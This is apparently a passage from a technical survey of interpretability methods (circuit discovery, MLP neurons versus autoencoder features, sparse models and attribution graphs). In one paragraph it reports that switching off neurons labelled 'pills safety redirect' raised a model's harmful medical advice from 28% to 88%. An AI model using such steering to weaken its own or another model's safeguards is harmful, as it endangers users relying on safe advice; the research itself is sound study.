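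Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as the number of people in an IOI sentence, and tested each variant's circuit on related variants. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. One-way transfer doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses two mechanisms, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain everything an easier one needs. For example, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but the circuit found on sums of two didn't work on sums of three.

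Comparing edges wouldn't have revealed much about which pairs transferred. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

Their alternative is to sort the prompts before averaging:

1. Score every edge on each prompt, and list the fewest edges that account for 99% of the prompt's total score.
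2. Compress each list to 20 numbers and group prompts with similar numbers, using a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Find one circuit per group with any existing method.

When the data mixed different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. Splitting the same data at random gave circuits that worked on both tasks. The results were weaker when the data mixed variants of a single task. For the seven pairs of variants that didn't transfer either way, the method mostly separated the variants, but only four pairs gave circuits that clearly specialised in one variant. Random splits showed a similar division in two of the seven. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than splitting at random. In these tests, Rai and colleagues told the algorithm how many groups to form, a number that a researcher with unlabelled data wouldn't know. They therefore treat the groups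 as hypotheses to test.

### One circuit per prompt

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) find a separate circuit for each prompt, but scores from a single prompt are noisy. With 1,000 edges allowed in GPT-2 small, circuits from single IOI prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, compared with about 65% for a circuit based on the whole dataset. They suggest that some edges score high on one prompt by chance, and that averaging over many prompts lowers those scores.

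One method is to write nine paraphrases of the prompt, build a circuit from each of the ten versions, and keep the circuit that best matches the model on the original prompt. On multiple-choice exam questions with Llama-3.2-1B, circuits chosen this way with 1.3% of the model's edges recovered about 60% of its behaviour on average. Circuits based on the original question alone needed about 52% of the edges to do as well. Averaging the scores over all ten versions didn't help, possibly because it lowers the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording.

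Choosing the best of ten circuits by their results on one prompt could select one that did well by chance. To check this, Wu and Barez compared the 500-edge circuits for one IOI prompt and its paraphrases with a 500-edge circuit for the whole task. All of them shared 66 edges, whereas two random sets of 500 edges would share about eight. The circuits therefore have a common core, but most of each circuit's edges are outside it.

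A circuit for one prompt can show which connections produced a particular answer, such as a diagnosis for one patient. Researchers have to compare many such circuits to learn whether the model would use the same connections for other patients.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, combine the circuits of 1,000 prompts into one circuit per task. They take the highest-scoring 10% of components for each prompt as that prompt's circuit, then keep the components that appear in at least half of these circuits. Across six tasks and five models, with EAP-IG scores and with heads and MLPs as nodes, the task's circuit contained a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. With individual neurons as nodes, the median was 3.9%.

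The high figure for heads and MLPs is less useful than it looks, because largely the same components appear in every task's circuit. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Many of the shared components are MLPs, which make up about 4% of the nodes in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks: removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another's. But the neurons selected by the vote were only a small part of what the model used on any one prompt.

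## Autoencoder features or raw neurons as nodes

Attention heads and whole MLPs have too many functions to label usefully. Researchers who want nodes they can label have mostly used autoencoder features, because they believed graphs of neurons would be too large and hard to read. Results from 2026 suggest that neuron graphs can be just as small.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced the method of building circuits from autoencoder features. They worked with Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and tested it on subject–verb agreement. "The parents" should continue with "are", for example, and "The parent" with "is". The method has five steps:

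1. **Insert autoencoders.** Train one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. Each has 32,768 features to describe vectors of 512 entries.
2. **Keep the errors.** An autoencoder rebuilds its vector imperfectly, and here the missing part accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Adding this error back makes the sum exact, so the model's output doesn't change. Each error becomes a node of its own.
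3. **Score the nodes.** Estimate how much the output would change if each feature or error took its value from the paired prompt.
4. **Score the edges.** Multiply the change in the earlier node by its effect on the later node, and by the later node's effect on the output.
5. **Apply thresholds.** Keep the nodes and edges with large enough scores.

For example, suppose a "plural noun" feature rises from 0 to 2 between the two prompts. If each unit of that increase raises a "plural verb" feature by 0.5, and each unit of the "plural verb" feature raises the output metric by 3, the edge between the two features scores 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

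To score nodes, Marks and colleagues averaged gradients over ten steps, as EAP-IG does, but they varied the activations directly instead of the input. This takes more computation because they had to process the layers one at a time. They considered it worthwhile because a single gradient underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

Circuits of autoencoder features needed fewer than 100 nodes to account for most of the model's performance on the agreement tasks, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. However, an error node is a whole vector that can carry a lot of information, so counting it as one node favours the autoencoders. Performance fell sharply when Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, and fell less when they removed those for attention and MLPs.

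Marks and colleagues also studied one circuit by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect that a relative clause has begun, and the model uses them to move the information about the subject's number to the end of the clause. To keep the labelling manageable, they used a high threshold that left 86 nodes. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21, so the labelled features account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

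### Removing an unwanted cue

Labels are most useful if people can act on them. Marks and colleagues tested this with a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses. In its training data, gender perfectly predicted profession, so the classifier could succeed by learning either one. Their technique, SHIFT, finds the classifier's circuit and ablates the features that a person, after reading them, considers irrelevant to the task. It needs no examples that separate gender from profession.

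The table gives accuracy in percent on balanced data. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50 in the second column. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups, one of which is male nurses.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
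| After ablating neurons instead | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT came close to the classifier trained on balanced data. Ablating neurons helped much less, even though the researchers chose the neurons using balanced data. The result is good evidence that people can use feature labels to change a model's behaviour, at least in a small model with an easily recognised cue.

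### The case for neurons

Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any entry of an activation vector, including the entries of an MLP's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this made neurons look worse than they are. They instead use the MLP's intermediate values, which is also what "neuron" means in the earlier sections.

The difference matters because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each intermediate value separately, which encourages the model to align concepts with individual neurons. The second matrix then mixes these values, and nothing encourages concepts to align with single entries of the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, one active neuron can change all 4,096 entries of the MLP's output, so a circuit made of output entries may need thousands of nodes to represent what one neuron does.

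Arora and colleagues compared neurons with publicly available autoencoders in Llama-3.1-8B on the same agreement tasks. They used 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. Circuits of intermediate values were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

A better attribution method closed the remaining gap. Each circuit consists of the k highest-scoring nodes, so noisy scores enlarge it by adding neurons that hardly matter. Arora and colleagues had been averaging gradients over ten backward passes. They replaced this with a single pass of relevance patching (RelP), in which they also held the attention patterns constant. They used these simplifications only for scoring and tested the circuits in the original model.

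A circuit of about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, now gave almost perfect results. It reproduced the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating it removed that preference. Arora and colleagues give the circuit's size as roughly 10² neurons, while the model has 458,752 MLP neurons at each position.

These circuits are less compact than they sound. Only MLP neurons were nodes, so the attention heads kept running and the circuits don't explain what the heads contribute. Arora and colleagues also needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness when they started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons.

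### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also tested whether neurons can show the steps of a short chain of reasoning. They asked the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall its capital. An earlier study of a different model had found these steps using cross-layer transcoder features.

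The method found 257 neurons with high scores. Arora and colleagues picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

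The match with the earlier study is less surprising because the researchers knew which steps to expect and chose less than a tenth of the neurons. The steering results are stronger evidence, since a misleading label wouldn't make a group's effect match its supposed role. In a further test on 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

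### Grouping and labelling neurons automatically

Choosing 23 neurons by hand takes time and can let researchers pick the ones that fit what they hope to find. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and labelling. It first traces the important neurons on a set of prompts, then gives each neuron two lists of numbers. The first records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second records how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token.

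Neurons belong together if both lists are similar. ADAG measures the similarity of the input lists, a, and of the output lists, b, sets negative values to zero, and combines them with the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with a = 0.9, but have different effects on the output, with b = 0.1. Their similarity is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. If one neuron raises the score of "Austin" and the other lowers it, b is negative and the similarity is zero. ADAG averages these values over the prompts and passes them to a standard clustering algorithm. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% of pairs under a simpler clustering method.

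A language model then writes descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs. Another model reads each description and predicts the group's numbers without seeing them. ADAG scores each description by the correlation between the predicted and true numbers, and keeps the one with the highest score.

Arora and colleagues compared ADAG's descriptions with those of a human expert on eight groups that researchers had put together by hand. For inputs, the average correlations were about equal, at 0.77 for ADAG and 0.78 for the expert. For outputs, ADAG scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The comparison gives ADAG an advantage, because its score for each group is the best of 20 attempts. The scores also depend on predictions made by a language model, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a description helps a person.

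Steering gave a more direct check. The model normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin", at 96.5% probability. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the other groups had little effect when switched off individually.

Another test of ADAG used a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give dangerous advice about pills. The user complains of earlier "ridiculous" advice and is in a hurry. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of responses. Switching off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, although incoherent responses also rose from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised harmful advice to 90%, and switching them off lowered it to 12%. Nobody had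 worked out the mechanism beforehand, so the match between labels and effects is better evidence for ADAG than the Dallas example. A person still has to choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the capitals and 20 for the pills.

### Weighing features against neurons

Neurons have the advantage of needing no extra training, whereas someone has to train an autoencoder for every part of every layer. Marks and colleagues call this training the main obstacle to using their method on larger models. Public autoencoders remove the need for it on a few popular models, but anyone who wants to follow a new model through its training still has to train their own.

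Using neurons as nodes also leaves no unexplained error in the MLPs, because the neurons' values determine each MLP's output exactly. In a feature circuit, an error node may strongly affect the answer even though nobody can label it.

The evidence on graph size is narrower because it covers only agreement, a simple grammatical choice. Neurons matched features on four kinds of agreement sentence in Llama-3.1-8B and came close in two Gemma-2 models. The Dallas experiments did not compare graph sizes. These results do not establish whether a particular group of neurons is the only one that could perform the task.

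The MIB benchmark provides some evidence from other tasks. Mueller and colleagues tried to locate variables, such as the country a city is in, by learning which entries of an activation vector, or which autoencoder features, to swap between two prompts. The table shows the percentage of swaps that changed the output as predicted, averaged over layers, with vector entries first and autoencoder features second.

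| Variable | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer (science questions) | 63 / 54 | 69 / 55 |
| Country of a city | 53 / 49 | 53 / 50 |
| Continent of a city | 66 / 64 | 68 / 64 |
| Whether to carry the one | 33 / 32 | 47 / 38 |

Features did no better than vector entries on any of these variables. Mueller and colleagues call the entries "neurons", but they took them from the residual stream, not from inside the MLPs. Their result therefore counts against autoencoder features but doesn't directly support the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues recommend.

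Readability is the best remaining argument for features. In Marks and colleagues' experiments, crowdworkers rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, but again these were neurons in the broader sense. Some MLP neurons in the agreement circuits are easier to interpret than others. One responds to plural nouns in several languages, which is what the task requires. Another responds positively to the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negatively to plural forms in other languages. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

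A sensible approach is therefore to start with MLP neurons and train autoencoders only if autoencoder features have better labels for the task. Arora and colleagues ask researchers who propose new feature-learning methods to at least compare them with MLP neurons.

### Training a model to have a small graph

Researchers can also train a model to use fewer connections, instead of looking for better nodes in an existing one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training small models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

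The nodes in Gao and colleagues' graphs are individual neurons, attention-head channels, and entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight. For each of 20 tasks, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

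One circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

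Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its simplified form has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which correctly indicates nesting. If the list grows to 40 tokens with no more open brackets, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should mistakenly use only one closing bracket. Gao and colleagues confirmed that long lists cause this mistake in the full sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting this new error is a harder test of the circuit than reproducing the behaviour researchers used to find it.

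Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

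They therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

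Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, avoid training from scratch by making only the attention of an existing model sparse. They add a gate to every link between two token positions in every head, and a closed gate blocks the link completely. Further training then minimises

expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ target

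The penalty on open gates grows while the model meets the target and shrinks when it doesn't. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links, or fewer than one link per token in an average head, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%.

Capability fell only slightly. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, compared with 3.48 before, and 2.29 for OLMo, compared with 2.25. These differences are equivalent to lowering the typical probability of the correct next token by about 2% and 4%. OLMo also kept most of its performance on various benchmarks. However, the researchers trained GPT-2 on texts of only 64 tokens and OLMo on texts of 512, so capability could fall more on long documents.

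Draye and colleagues then counted how many components they needed to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task where GPT-2 copies a sequence of letters, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9. On tasks such as IOI, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links. In graphs of transcoder features, explaining 90% of an edge's strength took 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions and 3.4 times fewer heads.

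These gains apply only to attention, and the MLPs are as dense as before. The extra training may also change how the model performs a task, even if its predictions stay nearly the same. A circuit found in the sparse version is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers would have to test it on that model.

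## Attribution graphs for a single prompt

An attribution graph divides each node's input into exact contributions from earlier nodes, for one prompt and one output position. Most methods in the earlier sections instead score parts of a model by changing them or by estimating the effect of a change. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the current form of attribution graphs in March 2025. They build a copy of the model in which learned features replace the MLP neurons, and trace contributions inside the copy. These contributions are exact for the copy, but researchers have to test separately whether the original model works the same way.

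### Replacing the MLPs with features

The method builds on Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, who trained one transcoder per layer. A transcoder takes the MLP's input x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of feature activations, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the MLP's, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when active. The contribution of one feature to a later feature at the same token is then

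activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The activation depends on the prompt, but the second factor is fixed once the transcoders are trained, so it can show how features connect in general. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar product, between token embeddings and an encoder vector, to study a feature in GPT-2 small without looking at any text. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames. With autoencoder features, the connection would run through the MLP's neurons and change from prompt to prompt.

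Transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

Models often strengthen the same feature in several layers, and separate transcoders then need a new copy of it in each. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also write to later layers. Write xˡ for the residual stream at layer l and yˡ for the MLP's output there. The encoder and decoder are

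aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, for all k ≤ l

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training adjusts all the layers together to minimise

loss = Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢˡ‖ · aᵢˡ)

The first part measures how badly the transcoder imitates the MLPs. The second penalises active features. The vector dᵢˡ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Since tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds about the same penalty however active it is, so the total penalty roughly measures how many features are active.

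Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had an average of 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, while the largest for Haiku had an average of 235 and an error of about 21.7%.

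Cross-layer features shorten paths through the graph. In one example, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. But a cross-layer transcoder is larger, because every pair of layers needs its own decoder matrix. A 36-layer model needs 36 encoders but 666 decoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU.

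### Matching the model exactly on one prompt

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder had the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues used only those that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Small errors also compound, since each layer's features read a residual stream that earlier errors have altered.

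Match rates vary greatly between studies. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. That test used prompts from a study of how AI agents store and retrieve memories, so the two figures don't show which replacement is better.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues remove the mismatch by building a local replacement model:

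1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs.
2. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.
3. At each layer and token, subtract the transcoder's output from the MLP's true output, and add this error back as a constant.

Every activation and logit now matches the original model's exactly. The error terms would guarantee this match even if the transcoder were useless, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

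The graph's nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the features active at each token, the errors, and the most likely output tokens. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold each feature applies to its input.

### Computing an edge

A feature's input before the threshold, called its pre-activation, is its encoder vector e multiplied by the stream vector. In the local replacement model, the stream is a sum of terms from earlier nodes, some of which attention heads have copied from other tokens. Multiplying each term by e divides the pre-activation h of a target t among its sources s:

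h_t = Σₛ A(s→t), where A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

An edge is therefore the source's activation a_s times a virtual weight w. For a source feature,

w(s→t) = Σₗ d_s(l) · J e_t

The sum covers the layers from the source's layer up to the one before the target's. The source writes the vector d_s(l) to layer l per unit of activation. The matrix J combines every route from there to the target through the residual stream and the attention heads. J is fixed for the prompt because the attention patterns and normalisation factors are.

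Suppose the residual stream has only two entries and the target is a "say Austin" feature with encoder vector (2, 1). Two other features are active at the same token, and no attention heads or normalisation intervene. One of them, a "Texas" feature, writes (1, 0) to one layer and (0.5, 1) to the next, for a total of (1.5, 1). Its virtual weight to the target is 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4.

| Source | Activation | Vector written | Virtual weight | Edge |
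|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 2 | (1.5, 1) | 4 | 8 |
| "capital" feature | 3 | (1, −1) | 1 | 3 |
| Token embedding | – | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Errors | – | (−1, 0) | −2 | −2 |

The edges add up to 10, which matches the direct calculation. The stream is 2 × (1.5, 1) + 3 × (1, −1) + (0, 1) + (−1, 0) = (5, 0), and its dot product with (2, 1) is 10.

As with any nonlinear component, only the feature's input (its pre-activation) can be divided exactly into contributions. If the threshold were 3, removing "Texas" would lower the pre-activation to 2 and switch "say Austin" off. Its activation would fall by 10, although the edge from "Texas" is only 8.

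One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the compute needed to build a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output and trace back only from the nodes that seem to matter most.

### Pruning by influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore estimate how much each node influences the output through all routes, and remove the nodes and edges that contribute little:

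1. Replace each edge with its absolute value, then divide it by the total of all edges into the same node. The edges into each node now add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix N.
2. Add up the routes of every length: B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I. Nᵏ contains the routes with k steps.
3. Read each node's influence on the output tokens from B, weighting the tokens by their probabilities.
4. Keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence.
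5. Repeat the calculation on the smaller graph. Score each edge by its value in N times its target's influence, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of the total.

In the example, the absolute values of the edges into "say Austin" total 14, and "Texas" contributes 8 of that total, or 57%. If "say Austin" has an influence of 0.5 on the output, "Texas" has an influence of 0.29 through it, plus any influence through other routes.

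With these settings, pruning typically removes about 90% of a graph's nodes and 99.8% of its edges, while the behaviour the graph explains falls by only about 20%. The completeness score measures explained behaviour. It is the share of a node's input that comes from sources other than errors, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence. After pruning, the removed nodes also count as errors. The table shows the trade-off for a prompt that asks for an acronym.

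| Share of influence kept in step 4 | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The replacement score is stricter than completeness because it measures whole paths, as the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to an error. If every node gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.90, but after three steps only 0.9³, or 73%, of the influence traces back to the prompt. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored much higher than per-layer transcoders on replacement (0.61 versus 0.37) but only slightly higher on completeness (0.80 versus 0.78).

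Because step 1 ignores signs, routes that cancel each other both count in full. This keeps opposing mechanisms in the graph, but a node with high influence may have little net effect on the answer.

### The Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a question Arora and colleagues later reused. The model correctly answers "Austin", but it might have memorised a link between the two cities instead of first identifying the state as Texas.

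The researchers labelled the features in the pruned graph and grouped similar ones by hand. One route leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". They also found signs of a shortcut that works alongside the two-step route.

After fixing the feature labels and groups, the researchers tested the graph on the original model by inhibiting one group at a time, setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model's answer was no longer a capital.

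The most convincing test replaced the intermediate step. The researchers identified the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce that answer, so the model must be able to use the state to find the capital. Similar swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but some needed stronger activations.

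A graph can also contradict what researchers expect. Lindsey and colleagues asked for a rhyming couplet, and the model followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had guessed that the model would choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. Replacing these features with one for "green" affected the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

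These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate, from their own judgement rather than a measured score, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even for those prompts, the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

### What a graph leaves out

Since the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information attention moved between tokens but not why it moved it.

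Error nodes leave another gap because they have no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, and the graph showed active features related to refusal. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. Transcoders probably do worst on unusual prompts like this one, because their training data contains few similar texts.

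A graph also omits inactive features, even though their inactivity can explain an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are inactive, among millions of other inactive features in the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant inactive features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

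Features can also be narrower than the concepts researchers have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. The researchers therefore group features by hand, which takes time and leaves room for subjective choices.

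### Connections that hold for every prompt

A circuit that applies to many prompts would be more useful than one graph per prompt. The part of a virtual weight that runs directly through the residual stream is the same for every prompt, so in principle researchers could read general circuits from these weights alone.

The main obstacle is interference. Because features overlap in the residual stream, almost any two have a nonzero weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues checked the weights of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens and found that, even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active at the same time. Such weights have no effect on the model's behaviour.

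One remedy is to rescale each weight V by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here E is the average over many tokens. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0, while a weight of 0.5 becomes 2 if the ratio is 4. The rescaled lists were much easier to interpret, but the ratio can turn a tiny weight into a major connection. The ratio also hides inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is 0 even though the connection matters.

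Restricting the analysis to a narrow subject works better. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the features active on the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that most connections between these features made sense. For example, features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" feed features for answers ending in 5.

### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder learns to match the MLPs' outputs, and different calculations can produce the same outputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates the problem with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. It needs two neurons per number:

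|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Transcoders trained on random inputs learned exactly this. Olah then set 5% of the training inputs to the same list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed an extra feature that detected p and produced the whole answer at once, although the original network processes p like any other input. Training favours this feature because activating one feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty.

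The memorised feature gives the right answer for p, but its output depends on the inputs in the wrong way, so it fails on nearby inputs. Suppose it outputs p multiplied by ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). For p, this is 1 × p, which is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the correct answer begins (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature alone gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

The difference shows up in the Jacobian, the matrix of how each output responds to a small change in each input. When Olah penalised deviations from the original network's Jacobian, the memorised feature disappeared. He presents this result as preliminary, and he doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition would blur the Jacobian.

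*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a further weakness of cross-layer transcoders, which can replace a calculation that has several steps with a set of one-step shortcuts. The paper's toy network has four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. Its first layer determines whether exactly one of a and b is true, and does the same for c and d. Its second layer checks whether both results are true. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly using only first-layer features, which acted as a lookup table for the 16 possible input combinations. Its graph therefore ran straight from the inputs to the final answer and skipped the step in between.

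The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it rises only a little when an active feature writes to more layers. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2. If four separate features each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, the lengths add up to 4. Because tanh levels off, the extra layers add even less to the penalty.

It is less certain how often this happens in language models. The paper compares graphs of how Gemma-2-2B recites a standard software licence. In the per-layer transcoder graph, general features for lists of verbs helped produce the next word, whereas the cross-layer transcoder graph looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows which graph is right. A lookup table is also far easier to learn for 16 inputs than for ordinary text.

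*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) provides some indirect evidence from Qwen3-8B-Base. Its transcoder uses exactly 360 features per token, with no fixed number for each of the model's 36 layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 on average, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer received only 0.9. Early features were evidently helping to reconstruct the later layers' outputs. But layer 16 received the most, 14.4, so the features were not all concentrated in the first few layers.

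### Testing the copy against the original

Ameisen and colleagues rely on perturbation tests to detect such differences in mechanism. They change a feature in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Part of the agreement in such tests is automatic. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so the experimenters choose a range of layers, calculate the changed MLP outputs once, and hold them fixed throughout that range. There, the direct effect of one feature on another has to match the edge because both come from the same weights. If the graph shows that A activates B and B activates C, inhibiting A will lower B almost regardless of how the model works, so the informative result is whether C and the output change too.

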